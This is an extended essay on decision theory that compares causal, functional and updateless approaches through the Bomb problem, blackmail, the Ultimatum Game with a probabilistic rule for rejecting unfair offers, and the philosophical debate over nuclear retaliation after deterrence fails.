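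Like Schwarz, MacAskill points out that the best procedure to have depends on what the world is like. He proposes global CDT, which applies CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one wants to assess. In Bomb, global CDT implies that before the forecast it was best to be someone who would take Left, and that the best act now is to take Right. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because the first judgement is about a character and the second is about an act.

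Heighn argues that you should want to be an agent who does X exactly when it is wise to do X, because the only way to do X is to have a decision procedure that does X. The blogger omnizoid quotes this argument in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* and identifies it as the likely crux of their 2023 debate. omnizoid tests it with a being who creates only those people who it predicts will cut off their own legs. These people would rather live with legs than without, but would rather live without legs than never exist. Heighn says that they should cut off their legs, because their decision procedure also ran in the creator's head and would have prevented their creation if it had given the other answer. omnizoid replies that only people who exist make decisions, and that nothing they do now could make them never have existed.

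Heighn is right that whoever takes Left is an agent who takes Left. But such an agent benefits because the predictor usually leaves the box empty, and an agent who sees the bomb has already missed that benefit. Heighn's two questions have the same answer only if the benefits of being predicted to do something are reasons to do it. According to FDT they are, but omnizoid denies this, so the supposed equivalence of the two questions cannot settle the dispute.

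Some of omnizoid's own examples are no better. He imagines gangs who beat up followers of FDT, but a commenter objected that these gangs respond to the theory someone holds, which makes the case unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. The predictor in Bomb, by contrast, responds only to the agent's choice, and a policy of taking Left gives the better average result.

Another commenter asked omnizoid to explain the dispute without using the word "rational", since both sides agree about who ends up with what. A third reader suggested that one side is asking which act is most useful in this situation, while the other is asking which decision algorithm is most useful in general and what it would recommend here. This removes much of the apparent disagreement, but the agent still has to make one choice and needs to know which question should decide it.

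### What the defenders' replies establish

MacAskill could not find a standard of success in the FDT paper. Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher who commented on MacAskill's draft, proposed that the best theory is the one whose policy has the highest expected utility according to the prior. MacAskill objected that this would make people ignore what they learn. For example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, would still have to choose avocado. Demski answered that a policy can respond to information. "Eat whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected value under the prior than "always eat avocado", so UDT recommends the hummus. This answer works because tasting a sandwich has no effect on what anybody predicted. UDT and ordinary updating lead to different choices only when what the agent would do in one situation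 affects what happens in another.

Demski also thinks that a decision problem has to explain how agents get into it. As Bomb is described, almost everyone with a policy of taking Left finds the box empty. He compares the critics to a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses despite odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, and then complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter compares taking Left to boarding a plane that later crashes, which we don't call foolish.

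Both comparisons get the timing wrong. The gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the outcome and had no choice left once they learned it. The agent in Bomb knows how things have turned out and can still pay $100 to live. The second commenter's other example is closer. A predictor offers a bettor a fair coin flip in which she wins $2 or loses $1, but if she wins, he pays only if he expects that she would have paid had she lost. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average, and someone who would back out gains nothing. If she loses, she must decide whether to pay after seeing the result, and many people would pay. But they may think that accepting the bet was a kind of promise, and the agent in Bomb never accepted anything.

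Demski's standard therefore answers MacAskill's complaint that "FDT gets more utility" has no clear meaning, but not his complaint about the act. Demski says that the two sides mean different things by a decision problem, since FDT treats the prior as all-important and its rivals give it no importance once the agent knows her situation. He also argues that if agents who follow CDT or EDT could choose a procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT over their own, while an FDT agent would keep hers. That is awkward for CDT, but no more so than the advice to bind oneself in advance, which some causal theorists already accept.

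A different reply tries to show that taking Left would do some good now. The predictor used a simulation, so the agent looking at the bomb may be the simulated one, and taking Left may then save the real person $100. Stuart Armstrong, commenting on MacAskill's post, argued that if the simulated agent also reads that she will take Right, then the agent is almost certainly simulated and should take Left. If the predictor worked in some other way and she knows his forecast, Armstrong thinks she should take Right.

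The probability that she is simulated depends on her policy. If her policy is Left, the simulated agent sees a bomb and the real one almost never does, so whoever is looking at a bomb is almost certainly simulated. If her policy is Right, both of them see a bomb, and the probability is only one in two. If she then switched to Left, she would have an even chance of burning to death. Someone who already follows FDT can find the argument reassuring, but it should not give anyone else a reason to take the bomb.

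It also assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real one. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which appeared on 29 June 2026, objects that a self-interested simulation would care about itself and not the real agent. It adds that its author knows he is conscious and that we can stipulate that the simulation is not. Some defenders doubt that an accurate model of a conscious person could lack consciousness, but the point about self-interest is harder to avoid. A commenter on MacAskill's post had already explained that UDT assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", so in effect an agent cares about her copies. Another reader replied that even a selfish person would bind herself to Left before opening her eyes, if she could. The first commenter answered that she had not bound herself, and that he did not know what to say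 to someone who therefore chose Right.

### When the method of prediction decides

MacAskill also criticizes the notion of dependence that FDT relies on. A predictor can do better than chance without simulating anyone. For example, he could look only at nationality if Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and gives the same advice as CDT. Many defenders think this is correct, because the agent's choice doesn't affect her nationality. In Bomb, however, it means that the agent should choose to burn if the dead predictor simulated her, but should pay $100 if he used statistics about her compatriots, even if both methods were equally accurate and she can see the bomb either way.

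MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in how a prediction comes about could reverse what is rational. His critics replied that every theory has such tipping points. A one-cent price rise can make a traveller switch hotels, but only when the two are almost equally good, so her choice hardly matters. The reply would work for FDT if dependence came in degrees, so that the advice changed only where the two policies had nearly equal value. Demski suggests something like this for the Scots. If one in ten Scots shares a childhood influence that helps explain the agent's choice, her choosing differently might mean that those Scots do too. Nobody has yet turned this suggestion into a general method.

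There may be no fact about which processes run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two machines compute different things if the sign means the same in both places, but they compute the same thing in different notation if its meaning is reversed abroad. He concludes that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret them. Armstrong replied that the results of one translate perfectly into those of the other, and that this is all FDT needs. That seems right about the calculators. But MacAskill also worries that if any translation counts, a great many unrelated processes will run the agent's algorithm, perhaps including some part of the American economy. The agent would then have to imagine all of them changing along with her choice of box.

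### Commitment theory and metaphysics

In the summer of 2026, after nearly seven years of argument over Bomb, *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* restated the case against FDT with a harsher example. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9 per cent of the time wakes only those he expects to cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. Defenders object to the phrase "for no benefit", since people with this disposition are the ones who wake up. The post answers that someone who has been awake for thirty years gains nothing from the act and knows it. It also says that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. That should make defenders cautious, although the idea of choosing as one would have bound oneself to choose also appears in academic philosophy, where Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory uses nearly the same rule.

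*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*, published on 8 July 2026, proposes commitment theory, which keeps FDT's advice but no longer calls it rational. It invites readers to make one "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who has made this commitment takes Left in Bomb out of loyalty to her past self. The post dramatises her last hour, in which she weeps, reaches for the safe box and finds that she cannot betray the person who made the commitment. It concedes that whether a human could really keep the commitment in that situation is an empirical question.

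This separates the agent from the act as MacAskill wanted, but it gives her less reason to take Left than FDT claims to give. Someone who never made the commitment has no past self to be loyal to. The predictor in Bomb died long ago, and if she committed only after his forecast, her commitment could not have caused him to leave the box empty. The post argues that people needn't worry about this because nobody was predicting them closely enough before they committed, but in Bomb somebody may have been. It is also not obvious why loyalty to an earlier plan should outweigh her life, when she made the plan herself and her earlier self would presumably be glad to see her live.

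Wei Dai, by contrast, objected to giving up the word "rational" before anyone had ruled out a more elegant theory on which we should always do what is rational. The post admits in a footnote that the proposal ultimately fails, because anyone who tries to justify taking Left ends up making claims about what exists.

In a follow-up, the same author focused on that worry. His key example is an agent who comes into existence and immediately receives a blackmail letter, so she has had no chance to commit herself to anything. He thinks a defender must explain what refusing achieves for her by appealing to something like other realities that matter as much as this one, or the possibility that she exists only inside a computation. He has some sympathy for such views but wants defenders to state them openly, because most people don't hold them.

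Some readers replied that no such beliefs are necessary. Probability theory assigns numbers to outcomes that never happen without implying that they exist somewhere, and an agent can likewise judge an act as part of the best overall strategy. One reader compared refusal to a poker player who rolls a die to decide whether to bluff and folds because of the result, even though raising would have been better. The comparison doesn't quite work, because in the equilibrium strategies that game theorists recommend, a player randomises only between moves with equal expected value. She loses nothing in expectation by following the die, whereas an agent who takes Left loses her life. The readers are right that the UDT formula can include unrealised possibilities without implying that they are real. But the formula only describes how such an agent chooses, and doesn't explain why she should die for the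 sake of possibilities that never came about.

### Keeping to the policy at any cost

Another LessWrong writer thinks that looking for this reason can be dangerous. The writer's post on quantum suicide changes mechanical blackmail so that the blackmailer threatens death for both parties. An agent who follows FDT refuses. If the letter arrives anyway, she dies, and she gains nothing from the worlds in which nobody threatened her. The writer argues that her refusal makes sense within the story only if those worlds are real and she thinks of herself as a single agent spread across all of them. Someone who takes this view seriously may come to see her own death as a small sacrifice, or may believe in "quantum immortality", the idea that people only experience the branches of reality in which they survive.

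The writer, who names the problem after Ziz LaSota, claims that this way of thinking has led several talented people to destroy themselves or get themselves killed. When a reader asked for evidence that FDT was responsible, rather than drugs or other influences, the writer conceded that they could not be sure FDT was the cause, or the only one. Another reader blamed the reckless use of powerful ideas by people who were already unstable.

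FDT doesn't imply that death is unimportant, since the calculation for Bomb includes the full loss, L, from dying. If a person convinces herself that she cannot really die, she sets L close to zero, and almost any risk to her life will then look acceptable under CDT too. Conclusions about a nearly infallible predictor also don't carry over to human beings, who often misjudge each other. With an error rate of only 1 in 100, FDT recommends the safe box to anyone who values her life at more than $9,900.

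The writer's warning still applies to an agent who overestimates how well other people can predict her. She may often face the threats that her policy was supposed to prevent, and each time she can tell herself that she was just unlucky. The writer's remedy is for her to love herself enough that leaving herself exposed to such a death would seem cruel.

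## Rejecting an unfair offer in the Ultimatum Game

The agent in the Bomb problem either takes the bomb or saves herself. In bargaining, an agent can also carry out a policy that hurts her some of the time and give way the rest of the time. The standard example of bargaining is the Ultimatum Game. An experimenter puts up $10, and one player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she rejects, neither gets anything. They play only once.

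The game is a simplified model of haggling. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, compares it to the sale of a used car in a town with one seller and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so any price in between benefits both. A buyer who won't go above $5,300 is offering the seller at most $300 of the $3,000 gain, which is equivalent to offering $1 out of $10 in the game.

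### Why CDT accepts $1

A responder who follows CDT accepts an offer of $1 because her only alternative is nothing. EDT also recommends accepting, because she already has the offer and rejecting it would only be evidence that she gets nothing. If offers must be in whole dollars, a proposer who knows she will accept $1 will offer that amount and keep $9.

As with blackmail, the CDT responder would gain by binding herself beforehand. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* describes a responder in a $100 game who promises to pay a friend $10,000 if she ever accepts less than $99.99. But the proposer can bind himself too, and the two may end up in a commitment race, each trying to commit first.

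People rarely behave as CDT recommends. Arbital reports an experiment in which responders accepted 96 per cent of $5 offers, 79 per cent of $4 offers, 45 per cent of $3 offers and 20 per cent of $1 offers. Acceptance rates vary between societies. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes a study in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected an offer of 30 per cent.

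An LDT responder considers how her policy affects the offer she receives. This protects her from a greedy proposer, but it also lets her take nearly everything from a CDT proposer who can predict her. Her best policy against him is to reject any offer below $9, which leads him to offer $9. Two LDT agents can't both get $9, however, and LDT doesn't determine which of them should back down. Yudkowsky's answer begins with an idea of what would be fair.

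### The rule and its derivation

Suppose $5 each is fair. The responder's simplest policy is to accept $5 or more and reject anything less, which gives the proposer no reason to offer less than $5. But if the proposer honestly believes the fair amount is $4.99 and offers that, the responder rejects it, and together they lose $10 over a one-cent disagreement.

Yudkowsky set out a gentler policy in his web novel *planecrash*, and Mikhail Samin restated it in 2024. The responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. The derivation is short:

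1. If the proposer makes a fair offer, she accepts and he keeps $5.
2. If he offers x, which is less than $5, and she accepts with probability p, he gets p · (10 − x) on average.
3. He gains nothing by being unfair if p · (10 − x) is below 5, which means that p must be below 5/(10 − x).
4. Every rejection destroys $10, so she should choose the highest p that stays under this limit.

| Offer | She accepts with probability just under | Proposer's average take | Responder's average take | Average loss to both together |
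|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | just under $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 71% | just under $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 63% | just under $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 56% | just under $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Arbital makes "just under" precise by raising the fraction 5/(10 − x) to the power 1.01. Compared with an even split, the proposer then loses about a cent on average by offering $4 and about three cents by offering $1, so less fair offers earn him slightly less.

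Schwarz's objection to refusing a blackmailer also applies to this rule. If the responder rolls a die to decide whether to accept a $4 offer and the result is to reject it, she gives up $4 when she can no longer influence the offer. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* asks whether people who sometimes pass up $3 in this way are being irrational, and a CDT agent would say they are.

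### Why this differs from retaliation

In *planecrash* the rule is a lesson for children. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post, quotes the scene, in which an adult stresses that the point is not to hit back harder the harder someone hits you. The chance of rejection does rise as offers get worse, from 17 per cent at $4 to 44 per cent at $1, but only by enough to remove the proposer's profit from being unfair. Any unfair offer still leaves him, on average, with almost the $5 he would have had from a fair one. The chance of rejection doesn't depend on how insulted the responder feels, and she needn't decide whether he was greedy or made an honest mistake.

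People in experiments punish much more severely. At the acceptance rates above, a proposer who offered $3 averaged $3.15, and one who offered $1 averaged $1.80. Arbital suggests that responders give the proposer, on average, roughly as much as he offered them. Offers of $4 are an exception. Responders who did well on a test of reflective thinking seem to have accepted 92 per cent of these, so proposers averaged $5.52 and the unfair offer was profitable.

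The harsher human pattern may have a purpose, because the smallest penalty that deters a low offer depends on how other responders behave. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, while a few "doves" accept it with probability 0.9, which gives $6.30. If proposers can't tell the two groups apart and more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering $3 earns more on average than the $5 from an even split. The other responders then have to reject $3 more often to deter it. With one dove in five, they could accept it at most about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent if there were no doves.

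The same arithmetic supports a much less drastic policy than always refusing in mechanical blackmail. A refusal costs the blackmailer a thousand times what he gains from a payment, so the agent can make his threat unprofitable by refusing only about once in 1,000 times. If she receives a letter anyway, she loses about $2,000 on average, half from payments and half from the rare refusals, compared with $1,000,000 if she always refuses. If publication would also harm others, the mixed policy reduces their risk by 99.9 per cent compared with always refusing. An agent who always refuses because "giving in encourages blackmail" therefore usually causes far more damage than deterrence requires.

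However, the blackmailer has to know her policy very precisely. If he judges her by her character, he can hardly tell someone who pays 999 times in 1,000 from someone who always pays. She could announce her policy, but he would have to believe that she will follow the die even when the result requires her to ruin herself.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the rule at work. Its author, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, told his boss how likely he was to stay after his annual review: 100 per cent with the top rating, 90 per cent with an average one, 70 per cent with a below-average one, and 50 per cent if he was put on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die, and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll. A commenter warned that such an announcement would permanently damage trust in most workplaces.

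The story's teachers also tell the children that carrying out threats outside such games is far more fraught and complicated, and that they won't learn about it for several years. One complication is that a rejection may harm other people. Arbital mentions unions among its examples of bargaining, and a hospital strike hurts patients who had no part in the wage offer. The rule bases the chance of a strike on what the employer would gain from an unfair offer, not on the harm to patients. A union that cares about patients may have good reason to put up with some exploitation.

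### A rock that demands $9

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, another LessWrong post, tests LDT in a symmetrical game almost the same as Slepnev's, in which both players name sums that may total at most $10. Suppose an LDT agent plays against a rock with "$9" painted on it. She can't change the rock's demand, so she asks for $1 and the rock gets $9. When two LDT agents play each other, they average at most $5 each. If being rational means winning, the rock seems more rational than LDT.

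The post extends this to every possible agent and concludes that none does best against every opponent. An agent that always yields to the rock does worse against a copy of itself than the rock would do against that copy. An agent that sometimes asks for more than $1 averages less than $1 against the rock, so it does worse against the rock than an agent that always asks for $1.

One commenter objected that the first comparison is unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. The LDT opponent yields to a natural rock but not to a player who turns herself into one, so the payoff depends on how a player came to demand $9, not only on the demand. The post's author replied that LDT agents would then be unfair opponents. This is awkward for a theory that relies so heavily on agents predicting one another, though the result concerns all decision theories and does not particularly support CDT.

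Under Yudkowsky's rule, the agent instead accepts $1 from the rock with a probability just under 5/9, so the rock averages just under $5 and nobody can profit by sending one. But if nobody sent the rock, she loses 44 cents on average and deters no one. Arbital therefore makes an exception for nature. A robot designed to demand $9 should get it at most 55 per cent of the time, but nobody should reject the "offer" of a field because it yields an unfair amount of grain. People seem to make a similar distinction, since they accept $2 much more readily when they know the experimenter didn't allow the proposer to offer more.

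The exception gives exploiters a reason to disguise their robots as rocks. Suppose the agent can't tell disguised robots from natural rocks, and the exploiters can predict her policy. If she always yields, she gets $1 from everyone. If she follows the rule, the exploiters gain nothing from a disguise and offer her $5, but she averages only 56 cents against natural rocks. The rule is better for her unless natural rocks outnumber potential exploiters by more than nine to one.

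A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* pointed out that a proposer may also fix his offer before he knows who the responder will be. Rejecting the offer can still do some good in the LDT sense if he chose it by considering how responders like her behave. If he didn't consider this, rejecting it does no good in that sense, as with the field.

### Repeated offers

The rule assumes that a rejection ends the negotiation, which is rarely true of a car sale. If the responder applies it separately to each new offer, the proposer can start at $1 and add a dollar each time she refuses. They are certain to reach a deal by $5, and on average he gets $8.33 and she gets $1.67, whereas a fair offer at the start would have given him only $5.

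To prevent this, she has to take into account what happens after she refuses. Let r be the probability that a rejection still leads to a fair deal later. Her probability of accepting x must then satisfy

p < 5 · (1 − r) / (10 − x − 5 · r)

If r is zero, this is the original rule. For an offer of $4, the limit falls from 83 per cent to 71 per cent when r is 0.5, and to 33 per cent when r is 0.9. If a fair deal is certain to follow, she should reject every unfair opening offer, because the proposer then risks nothing by making one.

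She could announce that any rejection is final, which would restore the original rule. But a buyer may come back for honest reasons, perhaps because he has learned that the car is worth more to him than he thought, and turning him away would then waste a good sale. She could instead haggle until he names his last offer and apply the rule to that, but he has an incentive to call an offer his last when it isn't. A responder who can't tell new information from tactics must risk either losing good deals or rewarding bad offers.

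### When both sides are honest

The idea behind the rule goes back to Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In its example, two agents get 8 points each if they fail to agree. One thinks a fair agreement would give them 12 each, while the other honestly thinks it would give her 11 and him 13. Yudkowsky advises her to refuse his proposal but to accept, for example, 10 for herself and 11 for him. Both then do worse than under her idea of fairness, so he gains nothing by having a different one. A commenter suggested that she could instead accept his proposal 80 per cent of the time, which would give him an average of 12 and her an average of 10.4.

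In the car sale, the total gain from trade is $3,000, and the seller thinks they should split it equally, at a price of $6,500. The buyer offers $6,200, which he sincerely believes is fair, perhaps because he had to travel to see the car. He would gain $1,800 instead of $1,500, so the seller accepts with a probability just under 1,500/1,800, or 83 per cent. About one time in six, there is no sale and they lose the $3,000 gain. A $300 disagreement between two honest people therefore costs them about $500 on average. The average loss per dollar in dispute is highest for small disagreements, at nearly $2.

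This is still far better than a fixed threshold, which would lose them the whole $3,000 every time. Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful compromise, in which each side gets what the other considers fair for them. The seller would gain $1,200 and the buyer $1,500, so only $300 would be wasted. But the buyer's share would then depend entirely on the seller's view, so the buyer could claim that the seller deserved almost nothing and still get the same amount. According to Arbital, Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give nobody a reason to misrepresent what they want.

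The rule is moderate only relative to the responder's own idea of fairness. If she sincerely thinks she deserves $9 of the $10, then under the rule she accepts an equal split less than one time in five, which destroys more than $8 on average. She will probably do badly, since a proposer who reasons similarly might offer her $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, leaving her about $4.50 on average. She therefore has a selfish reason to be reasonable, but someone convinced that she is owed almost everything can follow the rule faithfully and do a lot of damage.

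LDT itself doesn't determine what is fair. According to Arbital, nobody has derived a formal solution for two LDT agents from first principles, and the rule is an informal suggestion. Readers of Samin's restatement in 2024 knew of no derivation either, and none has come to light since. More generally, *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) points out that the original FDT paper doesn't specify how agents should choose between equally good policies.

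The closest formal work is *Cooperative Oracles*, a series of posts from 2017. It gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which she doesn't feel exploited, and proves that these sets overlap under certain continuity conditions. The players then choose an outcome in the overlap where no one can gain without someone else losing. In one example, two players would get 1 point each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it fair to get 1.1 and leave the other 0.8. Each also insists that the other lose a little whenever she herself gets less than 1.1, and they end up with about 0.77 each. The proof takes the fair sets as given, just as Yudkowsky in 2013 assumed a definition of fairness that he called "magical".

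## Retaliating after deterrence has failed

A responder who rejects an unfair offer in the Ultimatum Game gives up a few dollars. During the Cold War, philosophers asked whether similar reasoning could justify nuclear retaliation. In the case they considered, a state has sincerely threatened to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear strikes, and the enemy has attacked anyway. Retaliating won't undo the attack and will kill millions of people who had no say in it. A state that followed CDT and cared about those people would not retaliate, so its threat would do little to deter an enemy who knew this.

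### Kavka's paradox

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation, N, whose only reliable protection against a nuclear attack is the threat to retaliate. N can't count on bluffing, because leaks or spies might expose the bluff. But N recognizes that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate after a surprise attack. Retaliation would punish the enemy's leaders and keep them from dominating the postwar world, but it would kill many millions of civilians, and the fallout might destroy the human race.

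Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense, he probably has to form a real intention to harm innocent people if it occurs.
2. The intention would very probably deter the offense.
3. Both the offense and the retaliation would do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offense or less.
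4. If the offense occurred anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka assumes that when this much harm is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results. He limits the assumption to cases where doing otherwise would probably expose people to serious injustice, and where the best act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. Forming the intention to retaliate meets these conditions because the enemy will probably never attack, so it is right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out.

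This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious, since we think a man who sets out to commit a murder is as bad as a murderer even if his victim dies of a heart attack first. Kavka replies that under this principle we judge an intention only by the intended act, whereas a deterrent intention also influences the enemy. If it succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises.

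A second paradox is that even if N's leader ought to form the intention, he can't do so while he remains both rational and good. A good leader would regard the moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive, and a rational leader who regarded them that way wouldn't be disposed to retaliate. A solemn pledge to himself won't help, because he can't rationally intend an act without seeing sufficient reason to do it. He would have to corrupt himself, perhaps through a reeducation program that taught him to value retribution above innocent lives. Kavka therefore concludes that it can be right for a good person to try to become worse. A leader who is already vengeful enough to retaliate might do wrong by reforming himself.

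### Gauthier's defense of retaliation

The second paradox disappears if retaliating is rational after all. David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to derive morality from rational self-interest, argued in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984) that it can be. Duncan MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument for a state that only wants to minimize harm. In outline, it runs:

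1. Sincerely intending to retaliate minimizes expected harm, so it is rational to form the intention.
2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
3. Therefore retaliating is rational if deterrence fails, provided that nothing else has changed in a way the state did not foresee.

Gauthier judges the act by the intention behind it, while Kavka judges the two separately. As MacIntosh observes, Gauthier's approach looks like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were. Gauthier answers that rationality means serving one's aims. Someone who adopts the most useful dispositions and then acts on them will do better than someone who tries to get the best result from each choice separately, because nobody would fear the second person's threats.

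Mark Vorobej, whose reply MacIntosh discusses, accepts that we should judge acts by dispositions but objects that the best disposition changes. Before the attack, it is best to be disposed to retaliate, but afterwards it is best not to be. A state that follows its best disposition should then change its disposition and not retaliate. Gauthier had anticipated this objection. He thought the state had already allowed for the chance of failure when it chose its policy, so reconsidering would count that chance twice. MacIntosh finds this unconvincing because deterrence was still possible when the state chose its policy but is impossible after the attack.

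UDT reaches Gauthier's verdict without the premise that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. If "retaliate when attacked" was the best policy in advance, a UDT agent follows it. Vorobej asks her to choose again, taking the attack as given, but she never does that. She agrees with MacIntosh that deterrence has become impossible, but she already considered that possibility when she chose her policy. Vorobej's objection is therefore the same one Schwarz made about blackmail, that the agent is ignoring the situation she is actually in, and it doesn't reveal an inconsistency in UDT.

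The two arguments reach different conclusions in some cases. Gauthier's argument applies to a state that has formed an intention to retaliate. Under UDT, a state that never promised or intended anything may still have to retaliate if its enemies were trying to predict what it would do. But a sincere promise gives a UDT agent no reason to retaliate if she expected from the start that it would influence nobody.

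Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour, who study deterrence using game theory, believe that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees that the state will carry out its threat. A machine that launches the missiles automatically would provide such a guarantee, but it would leave the state with nothing to decide. Gauthier makes the stronger claim, which UDT also implies, that a leader who is still free to hold back should launch.

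MacIntosh himself thinks retaliating can be rational, but for another reason. He argues that a state in this position ought to change its preferences, because doing so will better satisfy the preferences it has now. Once it prefers to retaliate, retaliating is rational in the ordinary sense. This is very close to Kavka's self-corruption, except that MacIntosh thinks rationality requires it. His argument gives the people the missiles would hit no better reason to accept the attack.

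### Gauthier's second thoughts

Ten years later, Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) cast doubt on his own argument. He compares threats with assurances, using the example of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer whose crop ripens later will help with the first harvest only if he expects help in return. The other farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once he has been helped, he gains nothing by returning the help. But even if he does return it, he is better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone. Gauthier thinks this makes it rational for him to keep his word.

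A state that retaliates after its threat has failed is worse off than if it had never made the threat, because it suffers the harms of retaliation as well as the attack. Gauthier therefore proposes that it is rational to carry out a commitment that harms you only if doing so leaves you better off than you would have expected to be had you never made the commitment. He says that if this is correct, his defense of deterrence was mistaken.

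Gauthier's proposal falls between CDT and UDT. Under it, the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker should pay her driver, because she is better off alive and $1,000 poorer than she would have been in the desert. The state, however, should not retaliate after a surprise attack. Gauthier would also drink the poison in Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a benefactor pays you a million dollars tonight if you sincerely intend to drink something tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. Even after drinking it, you are far better off than if you had never formed the intention.

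But Gauthier's own example shows how the restriction can leave an agent worse off. Suppose that exchanging help is worth 8 to him with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while working alone is worth 5. Promising to return the help has an expected value of 6.4, so the promise looks worthwhile. If he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him with nothing when he could have had 5, so the new rule requires him to break it. His neighbor can foresee this. She would get 10 if he were certain to return her help, but a promise that he keeps only when he is lucky has an expected value of 8 to her, which is less than the 9 she gets by working alone. She refuses to help, and he gets 5. A UDT agent in his position would keep the promise even when unlucky, and would therefore get the help and average 6.4.

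Gauthier then considers whole policies of making and enforcing threats. A firm might punish every competitor that cuts its prices. Punishing one of them may cost the firm more than it gains, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. By that test, some retaliation can be rational after all. For nuclear weapons, the result seems to depend on the state's history. A state that has enjoyed forty years of peace because of its policy might be better off overall even after retaliating, while a state whose enemy attacks in the first month would not be. UDT's recommendation is the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how the policy has turned out so far.

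### Lewis's reply

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sided with Kavka. Gauthier had said that nobody could consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because he judged the two acts separately: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." Forming the intention can be right and retaliating wrong, although the intention may unfortunately cause the retaliation.

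Lewis also addresses the step from rational to permissible. He notes that Gauthier was writing about rationality and Kavka mostly about morality, but thinks this makes no difference if the state's aims are morally good and sufficiently urgent, because it would then be morally right to pursue them rationally and wrong not to. So Lewis grants, at least for such cases, the ethical premise that many people would reject. He instead denies the argument's earlier premise that a rational agent must do what her best policy prescribes.

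If deterrence really requires officers to intend to retaliate, those who stand ready to launch are protecting their country and are also prepared to commit a massacre. Lewis says that they are a mixture of good and evil, and that nobody needs to reach a single verdict on them. He has some sympathy for vengefulness, which he thinks is inseparable from loyalty to one's own people. But nuclear vengeance would mostly harm the enemy government's powerless subjects, whom he regards as victims of that government.

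The philosopher Anthony Kenny holds that it is wrong even to intend to kill innocent people if the enemy attacks. By contrast, *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein 1999) describes cases where a forbidden harm may become permissible once a threat has failed to prevent wrongdoing. This is easiest to accept when the harm falls on the wrongdoer, but most of the people a nuclear strike would kill have done nothing to forfeit their protection.

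Lewis's main point, however, is that real nuclear deterrence is very different from Kavka's case, because a commander who had just been attacked could not know that a counterattack would achieve nothing but vengeance. He would not know exactly where the bombs had exploded, how many of his people would survive, or whether the enemy was about to fire again. A counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining missiles or stop the war, but it might also provoke another attack. Launching one could be right as a terrible gamble, and intending to launch only in those circumstances would be right too.

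Lewis thinks this limited intention would be frightening enough to deter. Even an attack on missile sites alone would destroy much else, and the enemy could never be sure that the attack would stop there. He points out that the United States had deterred Stalin with a far smaller arsenal. It would therefore be wrong to form an intention to take useless revenge, because it would add danger without adding needed protection. This argument is persuasive for a superpower, but a state with a few inaccurate missiles may have no useful counterattack to threaten, and Kavka's problem remains for such a state.

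### When the policy pays

Lewis and Kavka disagree partly about facts, and a little arithmetic shows which facts matter. The formula here adapts the earlier comparison of harsh and mild policies, and the numbers are illustrations that come from none of these authors. Let p0 be the probability of an attack if the state has no policy of retaliating, and p1 the probability if it has one. An attack costs L, and retaliating costs a further R. The policy is better than having none if

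p1 · (L + R) < p0 · L

Suppose that the policy reduces the probability of an attack from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and that L is 100:

| Further cost of retaliating (R) | Expected loss with the policy | Expected loss without it | Does the policy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| 500 | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 900 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 2,000 | 21 | 10 | No |

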